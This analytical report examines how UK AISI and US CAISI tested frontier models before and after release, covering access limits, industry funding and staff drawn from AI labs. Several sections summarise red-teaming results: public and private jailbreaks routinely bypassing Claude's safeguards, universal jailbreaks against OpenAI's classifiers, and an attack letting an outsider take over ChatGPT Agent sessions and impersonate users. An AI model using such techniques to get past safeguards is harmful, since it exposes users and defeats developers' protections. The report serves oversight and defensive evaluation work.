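| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Institutes' report | 19 November, 28 days later | 18 December, 13 days later |
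| Testing window | "Limited period" | "Limited period" |
| Version tested | Pre-release version with built-in safeguards | Early version without all the planned safeguards |
| Areas tested | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| Comparison models | Earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o | The same three, plus the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

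NIST does not state how long testers had access to either model before release in its summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. CAISI signed its agreement with Anthropic 54 days before the upgraded Claude came out, so it had less than eight weeks of access before release if that access depended on the agreement.

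The institutes probably had black-box access, since their tests can all be done by sending prompts and reading the replies. They asked the models questions, set them tasks that required software tools, had experts probe them by hand and, in Claude's case, tried to break the safeguards.

The institutes spent part of each window getting the tests to work. According to the Claude report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff first ran trial versions on a set of practice tasks, looked for faults that might have held the model back, and adjusted the prompts and software before running the full tests. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. According to the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff added simple ways for it to recover from errors, found that some problems remained after the full run, fixed what they could and ran everything again.

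The institutes ran separate tests in most areas. For cyber ability, CAISI used 40 public hacking challenges, and AISI used 47 challenges, including 32 of its own private tasks. Each model had ten attempts at a challenge, and one success counted as solving it. AISI graded its tasks by the skill a person would need, from "technical non-expert" up to nation states. A "cybersecurity apprentice" meant someone with one to three years of professional experience.

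| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber challenges (CAISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Non-expert cyber tasks (AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Apprentice cyber tasks (AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (CAISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
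| General reasoning (AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

o1 showed the largest gain in hacking ability. It solved every public challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three others, all in cryptography. Experts from the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed records of its attempts. AISI also found that o1-preview, the earlier version already on sale, could warn a user when a hacking technique might set off network alarms and advise on how to avoid that. AISI expected o1 to be able to do the same.

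To test biology, CAISI gave both models multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Claude did significantly worse than human experts on three of the five sets. It did about as well as they did at reading data tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. CAISI found o1 generally comparable to the best existing models. AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings for either model.

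The least favorable findings concerned Claude's safeguards. CAISI got past them in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. AISI used both public and private jailbreaks and found that users could "routinely" circumvent the safeguards. Both institutes said this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' systems.

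### What the joint reports could establish

The reports are good evidence that neither model was far more dangerous, on the abilities tested, than models people could already use. They are much weaker evidence of exactly how capable each model was. Claude solved 13 of the 40 public cyber challenges (32.5%), and the best comparison model solved 14. AISI's apprentice set had only 14 tasks in the Claude test and 13 in the o1 test, so one task moved a score by seven or eight percentage points.

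Some of the figures are also inconsistent. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI give o1's apprentice score as 46% in the summary of findings and 36% in the detailed results, and NIST repeats the lower figure. The higher one is more likely to be right if the set had 13 tasks, since six out of 13 is 46% and no whole number out of 13 comes to 36%. The upgraded Claude averaged 57% on the machine-learning challenges in November. A month later it was one of the comparison models for o1, and the best of those averaged 49% on the same challenges. Either US AISI left Claude out of that comparison or the same model scored at least eight points lower the second time. Both problems look more like the hurried work of small teams than a sign that a company influenced the results.

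The institutes were open about most of the limits:

- **The time was short.** They expected real users to find ways of improving the models' performance, and of getting past Claude's safeguards, that the testers had not found.
- **The spending was low.** They spent much less per task than a person would have cost, which may have understated what the models could do.
- **The cyber tasks were mostly easy.** Only two of AISI's tasks were at expert level and none at the level of a nation state. AISI said it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities.
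- **The biology tests avoided weapons.** For Claude, CAISI tested ordinary research skills and not knowledge of biological weapons.
- **The versions could differ.** They made no claims about other versions of o1, and warned that an updated Claude might give different results.

In both reports, the institutes also told readers not to take the results as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. These limits all make it hard to rule out a danger, which is what a government would most like to do before a release. The public biology results were particularly uninformative because they left out the weapons knowledge that only governments hold. AISI may have learned much more about biology than it published. It wrote on its website that its evaluations, including those it could not publish, gave governments an "empirical basis" for deciding whether to intervene.

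The institutes showed some independence in the two tests. They chose their own comparison models, and AISI relied largely on tasks not taken from public sources, which a developer was less likely to have trained on. The institutes also published an embarrassing result about Claude's safeguards four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Anthropic had volunteered for the test and presumably knew this could happen.

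Neither test seems to have changed a release decision. The institutes shared their findings with both developers before release, but NIST does not mention any resulting delay or new safeguard. The companies described the tests as a partnership, and Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) use the same phrase, a "continued effort to partner with external experts". Anthropic may have made fixes that it did not announce. It could also have argued that holding Claude back would achieve little, since people could already jailbreak its competitors. The Center for AI Policy was more alarmed. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, it concluded that the biology and safeguard results together revealed "significant shortcomings".

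### Testing without legal force

The Ada Lovelace Institute had objected to this arrangement before either joint test. Its *Safety first?* drew on conversations with dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations or on safety in other industries, such as pharmaceuticals. Some of its objections would apply to any test of a model. A developer can train a model on the test questions, and a model that looks safe in a laboratory may be unsafe in a particular product. According to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*, the institute's later report, *Under the radar?*, similarly concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot establish safety on their own.

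The Ada Lovelace Institute also objected to the voluntary system. AISI could usually only prompt a model and could not examine its training data. A developer could also let AISI test one version and then sell another, which the Ada Lovelace Institute called a "bait-and-switch" dynamic. It compared AISI's lack of power over releases to a system in which a drug company sets the standards for its own drugs and the regulator cannot refuse approval. It wanted AISI to be able to demand models, training data and documentation, and wanted AISI and other regulators to be able to block releases.

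The o1 test partly supports the point about versions, because OpenAI supplied an early model that worked badly with tools and lacked some of the final safeguards. OpenAI was probably not being underhand, since missing safeguards make it easier to measure what a model can do, and the institutes reported both problems. But the institutes had to test the version they were given, so they could not show how the model OpenAI sold would behave.

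The government argued that voluntary access was the only kind available in time, and Sunak made the point about speed at Bletchley. DSIT added that competition law and concerns about intellectual property limited what companies could share directly with each other, and it expected AISI's tests to work as an early warning system. The timing partly supports the argument about speed, since AISI was testing a near-final Claude model less than eight months after the summit, and Britain had still not given it a legal right of access in late 2026.

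The EU was already setting up an AI Office with a mandate to evaluate frontier models, as the Ada Lovelace Institute noted, so calling voluntary access "the only kind available" is too strong, although in May 2024 that office was only getting started. Voluntary access was quicker to arrange but easier to lose. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

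The two powers that the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for would have had different effects in 2024. A right to demand models would have solved the lack of access, including to Claude 3. It would have made less difference to the joint tests, where both developers cooperated, except perhaps by getting the institutes more time or a more finished o1. A power to block releases could in principle have mattered in those tests, but the results would hardly have justified blocking either model.

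## The 2025 safeguard tests with Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2025 AISI and CAISI worked much more closely with Anthropic and OpenAI than in the joint tests of 2024. Each 2024 test covered one model over a short period and looked mostly at what it could do. The 2025 work went on for months and concentrated on safeguards. The testers assumed that a model might have dangerous knowledge and tried to extract it despite the developer's safeguards. The companies gave the testers far more information than before and published the results themselves on 12 September 2025, in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

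### What the developers handed over

Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks attempts to get forbidden answers out of a model. They tested the system on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In May, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI separately looked for ways an attacker could take over ChatGPT Agent.

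| | Anthropic, to both institutes | OpenAI, to AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype safeguards | Early classifiers before release, and newer ones as the company improved them | Non-public prototypes of its safeguard systems |
| Reduced-safeguard versions | Models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected | Models without certain guardrails, and some defences switched off for testing |
| Internal documentation | Safeguard design, known vulnerabilities, safeguards reports, detailed content rules | Safeguard design and internal policy guidance on biological misuse |
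| Live information | The scores that the classifiers gave to messages | The written reasoning of its internal monitoring models |
| Contact | Daily at critical times | Roughly weekly meetings |

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped the team understand how the system was built, but OpenAI does not mention sharing an unprotected version or internal documents for that project. Neither company mentions sharing a model's weights or training data with either institute.

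The documentation helped testers decide where to look. Anthropic says it saved them from "searching blindly for weaknesses". But the testers therefore started from the company's own list of known problems and rules about what a model should refuse. If Anthropic had left a component out of the documents, the testers would have been less likely to examine it. Nothing suggests that it did, but the institutes had no legal right to check.

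The testers had some influence over the access they received. OpenAI built special configurations for AISI in response to its early results, so access improved as AISI learned what it needed.

### What the institutes found and the companies fixed

CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, apparently in the version already on sale. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it later built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

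AISI attacked a prototype of the biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. This cycle continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforces its rules and how it trains its classifiers. Some of the flaws came from how the product was set up and would have let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

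According to OpenAI, AISI thought the full system was substantially stronger by the end. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on a wide range of forbidden requests, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would set off the same warnings and eventually lose their account. That is plausible, but it relies on OpenAI's enforcement, and OpenAI had switched off account bans so that AISI could do its testing.

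Anthropic describes five kinds of weakness but does not say how many individual flaws the testers found. They found some before release and others afterwards. Anthropic patched one group of flaws directly. After another discovery, it restructured its safeguards because it concluded that a patch would not fix the underlying problem. When it published its account, it was still using the testers' latest universal jailbreak to improve its defences.

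These accounts are fairly good evidence that the tests made the products safer. Companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own defences, and a one-day fix for a flaw that could expose users' accounts is a concrete benefit. It is less clear how safe the products were when testing stopped, because OpenAI does not say whether it closed every vulnerability AISI reported, and Anthropic gives no dates for its repairs. Outsiders also can't tell how much of OpenAI's improvement came from AISI, because OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other safeguard testing.

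### Who published the results

The institutes wrote their own technical reports in 2024, but in 2025 they published short notices that linked to the companies' posts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but described no individual finding. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* followed on 25 September and credited CAISI with having "assisted American AI developers" for the past year.

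As a result, even AISI's favourable verdict on OpenAI's safeguards reached the public in OpenAI's words. Outside summaries had to rely on the companies too. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, mostly condenses the two posts. It dates them to 6 October, although both are dated September.

The institutes had good reasons to hold back details, since a full report on a safeguard could help people defeat it and some of the flaws might still have been unfixed. But those reasons don't explain why neither institute published even a short summary of its own. The 2024 report on Claude had described the weakness of Claude's safeguards in general terms, and either institute could have published how many serious flaws it found and how many remained. Nothing in the record shows that the companies asked for silence.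 CAISI was also working for an administration that wanted it to help American firms, which may explain the tone of its notice better than pressure from OpenAI or Anthropic.

After the institutes published their critical 2024 report, Anthropic gave them prototypes, internal documents and unprotected models. This is some evidence that they can criticise a company without losing access. The evidence would be stronger if they had published another critical report after receiving the deeper access.

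### How thin access changes what a pass means

When a test finds nothing, either the model lacks the dangerous ability or the testers missed it. The chance that they missed it depends partly on what the developer gave them.

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 new models have a particular dangerous ability, and that the test never raises a false alarm. With good access, the testers catch the ability 90% of the time, so they find 180 of the dangerous models and miss 20. Those 20 pass along with the 800 harmless models. The chance that a model has the ability is therefore 20% before the test and about 2.4% (20 of 820) if it passes.

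If limited access cuts the detection rate to 50%, the testers miss 100 dangerous models, 900 models pass, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to 11.1%. In general, if p is the chance before the test that a model is dangerous and d is the detection rate, the chance after it passes is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

| Detection rate | Dangerous models missed | Models that pass | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
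|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| 70% | 60 | 860 | 7.0% |
| 50% | 100 | 900 | 11.1% |
| 20% | 160 | 960 | 16.7% |
| 0% | 200 | 1,000 | 20.0% |

The bottom row roughly describes testers who can't get past a protected model's refusals. They could still truthfully report that they found no dangerous ability. A minister who assumed a detection rate of 90% when the real rate was 50% would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of more than four.

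Thin access makes a flag less reliable when the test produces false alarms. If the test wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models, then with good access 69% of flagged models would be dangerous, compared with 56% with thin access. A developer that gave the testers little access would therefore also have better grounds for disputing a bad result.

The detection rates here are invented, and nobody has published real ones for the institutes' tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and public evaluation reports, and gives reasons to expect limited access to lower detection rates. It divides access into three parts, all of which the developer controls.

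| Part of access | Thin version | Fuller version | What testers are likelier to miss when it is thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Prompts and answers only | Filter responses, retraining or the model's inner workings | Abilities that the testers' prompts fail to draw out |
| Information | A list of safeguards and a few assurances | Internal test reports and full records | Blind spots in the company's own tests |
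| Time | A week or less | At least 20 working days | Anything that needs a new test, or a repeat of a failed one |

Charnock and colleagues argue that more of one part of testers' access does not fully make up for a lack of another. Documentation is of little use to testers who don't have time to read it, and some hidden behaviour is very hard to find by prompting alone, even with complete documentation.

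They treat the 2025 safeguard work as an example of the best access that companies currently give, but that access did not become standard for every test. AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, another 2025 Anthropic model. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Documentation also affects how well testers can check a company's claims. OpenAI told METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues class such assurances as the minimum level of disclosure. A yes-or-no assurance is useful if the company is honest and its own tests were good. Full records would let testers see whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak test.

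Deeper access has a drawback in safeguard tests, because it makes flaws easier to find than they would be in real life. OpenAI pointed out that AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors and attack without losing its account, which ordinary attackers can't do. Some of the failures AISI found would therefore have been much harder for a criminal to discover. But deeper access also makes a good result more convincing, because the safeguard has held up against better-equipped testers.

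Companies have security reasons for limiting access as well as commercial ones. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, draws on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts, including people from AI companies. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert list seven kinds of security risk from outside access, such as theft of the model and misuse of a tester's login details. Even someone who can only send prompts might collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access.

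Hurel and colleagues still conclude that restricted access can reduce testers' ability to identify risks and that blanket restrictions are the wrong response. They recommend matching protections to the type of access, for example by using logins that expire automatically and secure computing environments from which nobody can copy a model's weights. They found that decisions about access were ad hoc and that companies and testers did not use the same terms.

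Although Google supported the project by Hurel and colleagues, their conclusions largely favour more access over developers' worries. They covered private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators, so their findings apply to AISI and CAISI only by analogy. Security objections are probably weaker against a government institute that already handles secret information about weapons. Hurel and colleagues also borrow their levels of access from Charnock and colleagues, so the two papers don't independently support that scheme.

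### Examiner or consultant

An examiner sets a standard, judges whether the work meets it and reports to someone other than the person being examined, whereas a consultant finds problems for a client, who decides what to do about them. The difference matters because the public can rely on an examiner's silence only if the examiner would have reported a failure.

Much of the 2025 work looks like consulting. The institutes reported their findings directly to the companies' engineers, and the companies chose the fixes and wrote the public account. OpenAI says it did not tie AISI's work to any particular launch, so the safeguards did not have to pass at any point. Neither institute published a standard for them to meet. AISI tested for biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies", which is a reasonable way to check whether a safeguard works but does not test whether those policies forbid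 the right things.

The US centre already planned in 2024 to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's announcement, so this work was not a late departure from a stricter role. AISI says it works with developers both to help governments understand the risks and to help the companies make their systems more secure.

The first of those purposes is closer to an examiner's job, and some evidence supports it. CAISI kept investigating the flaws in ChatGPT Agent after its first analysis suggested they were harmless. AISI judged OpenAI's safeguards as a whole as well as listing their faults. Anthropic says that the institutes questioned its assumptions and identified places where its account of likely threats might need more evidence. If AISI also reported its findings frankly to ministers, it was acting as an examiner for the government, even though the public saw only the consulting. There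 is no public record of what it told them.

The public evidence better supports the view that AISI acted as a consultant, but this does not amount to capture, because the public interest was in stronger safeguards and the companies seem to have strengthened theirs. Consulting for a developer does make it harder for AISI to judge that developer later, because its testers will be assessing defences they helped design, as they partly were when they concluded that OpenAI's safeguards had improved.

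Institutes also depend on developers continuing to invite them. Ticong points out that an institute that misses the period before release can still find problems afterwards, but too late for the developer to change its safeguards before launch. This happened to AISI with Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026.

### The research agreement with Google DeepMind

In December 2025, AISI also became Google DeepMind's research partner. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes an agreement that extended two years of model testing to joint research. DeepMind would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two sides would publish together. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes dedicated joint work between the teams.

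They chose three subjects. They will study how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, and how AI can harm people's wellbeing even while following their instructions correctly. They will also simulate real work tasks to help predict how AI could affect the labour market.

The agreement could let AISI learn about DeepMind's methods and concerns much earlier than testing alone does, because a tester usually sees a model when it is almost finished. That would make AISI less dependent on the documents that arrive with a model. But DeepMind still decides which data and ideas to share, and Isaac and Larter describe the chosen subjects as ones where DeepMind has expertise. Research on the company's weak points would probably be more useful to AISI as a tester.

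The agreement was part of a wider deal, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which promises AISI "priority technical access" to DeepMind's frontier models and more exchange of technical information, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. The memorandum lasts 36 months, is not legally binding and creates no financial commitments. The wording on access is not much firmer than in Rishi Sunak's June 2023 announcement, since it sets no minimum testing time and does not require access before release.

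In *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, Kahn (2025) reported the deal mainly as one about science and clean energy. DeepMind also agreed to explore a version of its Gemini model for government departments and to seek to develop one based on England's school curriculum. British scientists were to get priority access to its research tools. DSIT was therefore both AISI's parent department and Google's partner. A critical report on a Gemini model could have been awkward for ministers who were promoting Gemini in schools. The pressure would come from AISI's own government, although Google would benefit from it.

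The UK government did consider conflicts of interest in one area, public contracts. Under the memorandum, taking part neither helps nor hurts Google in competing for them. No similar clause protects AISI's freedom to criticise Google's models. Joint authorship could also make the testers more sympathetic to DeepMind's researchers, in the way Kwak describes, without either side intending it. So far this is only a risk, because the agreement is recent and there is no evidence that it has changed a test result.

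### Industry money in AISI's grants

Companies also contribute to the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI created in July 2025 to pay outside researchers for work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. The fund began with over £15 million and backing from governments, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The UK government announced that AWS would provide up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic would also contribute computing resources.

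In 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft joined the AI Alignment project. The AI Security Institute announced £12 million of new funding, bringing the total to £27 million. It also announced the first 60 grants. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, and the charity Renaissance Philanthropy helped administer the grant. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million.

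| Contributor | Contribution | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $7.5 million (£5.6 million) | Grant to the fund |
| AWS | Up to £5 million | Cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | Amount not published | Computing resources |
| Microsoft | Amount not published | Support for the fund |

OpenAI's grant is about 21% of the £27 million and equals nearly half of the new money. The announcements don't make clear whether the £27 million also includes the full value of the AWS credits. If it does, OpenAI and AWS account for up to £10.6 million, or 39%.

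The grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. According to UK AISI, researchers can also receive computing credits, credits for using AI models and advice from AISI's alignment team. When the fund launched, OpenAI was not yet a contributor, but the advisory board included Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, as well as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser.

This money is less closely tied to AISI's tests than the access agreements are. It pays for research outside the institute, and AISI could still test models without it. OpenAI says it wants to support independent research outside the leading companies, and public funders such as UK Research and Innovation also contribute.

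Company grants and credits are more likely to influence the wider field, through the academic capture that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described. A government might ask independent alignment researchers to check a company's safety claims, or AISI's judgment of those claims. If more of these researchers rely on company support, it will be harder to find someone with no connection to the industry.

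## Staff who came from the laboratories

Some of the institutes' technical leaders used to work for the companies they now test. All three technical leaders named on the AI Security Institute's website in mid-2026 had worked at or with a frontier developer. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to his *Why I joined AISI*. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, was OpenAI's governance lead until she left for the institute in 2023, according to Civil Service World's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Chris Summerfield, the research director and an Oxford neuroscientist, started collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up, according to a UK government report on the institute's early hires.

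Leung also became the prime minister's AI adviser, so her view of the risks reached Downing Street directly as well as through AISI. The institute's other leaders had different backgrounds. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor.

In the US, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models, is CAISI's head of AI safety, according to Transformer. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. Three months before she left, the centre reported that it could get past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude in most cases. That is some evidence that she did not go easy on a future employer, although it is only one report.

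Neither institute publishes a count of its staff by previous employer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says only that its technical staff have experience from industry, academic and non-profit laboratories. It has about 200 staff in total, according to *Director AISI*, its June 2026 advert for a new director. A few well-known hires are therefore weak evidence of how many testers came from the companies.

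### How AISI recruits and what it pays

British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates that process, that it was competing for people who expect to start work about a week after applying. The law allows the Commission to exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

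Departments usually need the Commission's permission for each senior appointment of this kind. For AISI, the Commission tried "class approvals", which set conditions for a type of job in advance so that AISI can choose anyone who meets them without asking each time. AISI has to give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it has hired. The Commission later increased the number of exceptions AISI could use and extended the approach to other organisations.

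The published conditions cover the type of job and the method of selection, but not a candidate's ties to the companies that AISI tests. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 senior AISI appointees, including heads of testing and alignment, but not their previous employers. All 15 had temporary appointments of 24 months. The civil service can make such staff permanent, but anyone on a two-year contract has reason to think about the next job, and the companies AISI tests are obvious potential employers.

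AISI also pays technical staff much more than their civil service grade would normally earn. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist AISI*, a job advert, gives this scale:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505 to £52,505 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195 to £59,195 | £105,000 to £115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230 to £66,230 | £125,000 to £135,000 |

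The allowance makes up about half of the total at every level. A level 6 scientist earns more than the bottom of the £100,000 to £162,500 range that AISI advertised for its director. Even so, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI attracts top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, but doesn't say how much less. Comparing salaries alone would understate the gap, since AI companies often pay partly in shares.

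### Conflicts of interest and later jobs

The general rules for government staff cover some of the risks. In Britain, the Civil Service Management Code requires officials to declare shares whose value they could influence through their position, and their department can tell them to sell. Under the Business Appointment Rules, senior officials may need permission for a new job for up to two years after they leave, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying.

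US federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects their own finances, or those of a company they are negotiating with for a job. Ethics rules generally bar them from working on specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises it. Former officials can usually join a company they dealt with, but they can't represent it to the government on the specific matters they handled.

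These rules mostly cover money and particular dealings. A researcher could sell all her shares, wait out the year and still assume that her former colleagues measure risk the right way. James Kwak described this kind of influence.

It is also unclear whether AISI adds anything to the general rules. According to its advert for a director, candidates should be capable of "securing cooperation while maintaining independence and public trust" in dealings with developers. The advert mentions security checks and an expected stay of three years, but not shareholdings or later jobs. Candidates get a longer information pack, and AISI may well have internal rules, such as keeping testers away from their former employer's models. Such a rule would matter, for example, in its December 2025 partnership with Google DeepMind, where AISI's chief scientist used to lead a team.

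### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday, and by Thursday the White House had pushed him out, according to a Washington Post story summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Two of the Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, and one said that some senior White House figures had not known beforehand that he had been chosen.

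Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

Mitchell also reports the Commerce Department's version, in which the department selected Chris Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, without giving a reason. The Daily Signal corrected its story, which had first said that Burns would leave CAISI. The two versions are compatible if Burns's first week was also his onboarding, but they give different impressions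 of who made the decision and why.

Most later accounts don't add independent evidence about the motive. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Post for the claim that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer reported that people attributed the removal "in part" to antipathy towards the company. In an August letter, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the commerce secretary for the specific justification, and wrote only that "many believe" hostility to Anthropic was the cause (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

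The Anthropic explanation is probably right, since it fits the timing and no official has offered another, but it rests largely on the accounts of a few anonymous people. If it is right, the removal is an example of political control, because the White House was acting against someone linked to a developer it was fighting. Nothing suggests that a company asked for the removal.

The administration seems to have objected to one particular company rather than to industry ties in general. Christiano, who had come from OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety three months after the decision. He held a less senior position, so the comparison isn't exact.

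### Loyalty and scarce expertise

People still had reasonable grounds to worry about Burns's loyalties. He would have overseen tests of models built by his recent colleagues at Anthropic and by its competitors. He might have been too gentle with Anthropic, or too harsh for fear of seeming gentle. A competitor could have blamed a bad report on his background even if the report was fair.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. Giving up the stock removed a financial interest, but not friendships or habits of thought. The usual remedy for those is recusal, or stepping aside from decisions about a former employer. Recusal works fairly well for one tester in a large team but badly for a director, especially at a centre of perhaps 30 people that deals with only a handful of developers.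 If Burns had recused himself from decisions about both of his former employers, he would have missed much of CAISI's most important work.

With the removal, CAISI also lost someone who had recently done research inside two frontier laboratories. Fall had long experience of running public science, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he too was resigning after three months. Burns's treatment could discourage other researchers from applying, since they would have to give up shares for a job that might last four days. This undercuts Michael Kratsios's hope of recruiting such people for tours of duty.

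Keeping laboratory alumni out may reduce the risk of cognitive capture but increase the risk of information capture. Without people who can spot gaps in a developer's account, an institute has to rely more on what the developer chooses to explain. For ordinary testers, recusal and disclosure are probably better than exclusion. The case for a stricter rule is stronger for a director, who decides what to publish and which company to test next.

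### What studies of other regulators found

Economists have studied the effects of the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they oversee. Their conclusions vary by agency, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025).

The best evidence for capture comes from Tabakovic and Wollmann's 2018 working paper on the US patent office, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* Patent examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later take better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

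Their model, in simplified form, is y = θx + m, where y is how much protection the examiner grants, x is how much the examiner wants to work for the firm, and m is how much protection the examiner honestly believes the application deserves. Capture means that θ is greater than zero. The difficulty is that x and m can rise together, since an examiner might admire a firm for filing good applications.

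The patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random within each technical speciality, so examiners can't pick easy cases from firms they like. The study compared each examiner's decisions on the firm that later hired them with their decisions on other firms, and adjusted for firms that did better with every examiner.

Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers, or 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. That is roughly the difference between granting 67 applications in 100 and granting 76 to 79. Other results make an innocent explanation less likely:

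- **Nearby firms.** Examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might also have looked for work.
- **Hiring booms.** The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring more.
- **Home ground.** Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old university, and this predicted where they would get jobs. Examiners who stayed in government didn't show the pattern.
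- **Weaker patents.** Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests lower quality.

Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that this pattern does not require an explicit deal, since a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce it too. They do not recommend limits on the jobs examiners take later, because a waiting period could discourage talented people from joining and the prospect of a good job may make examiners work harder.

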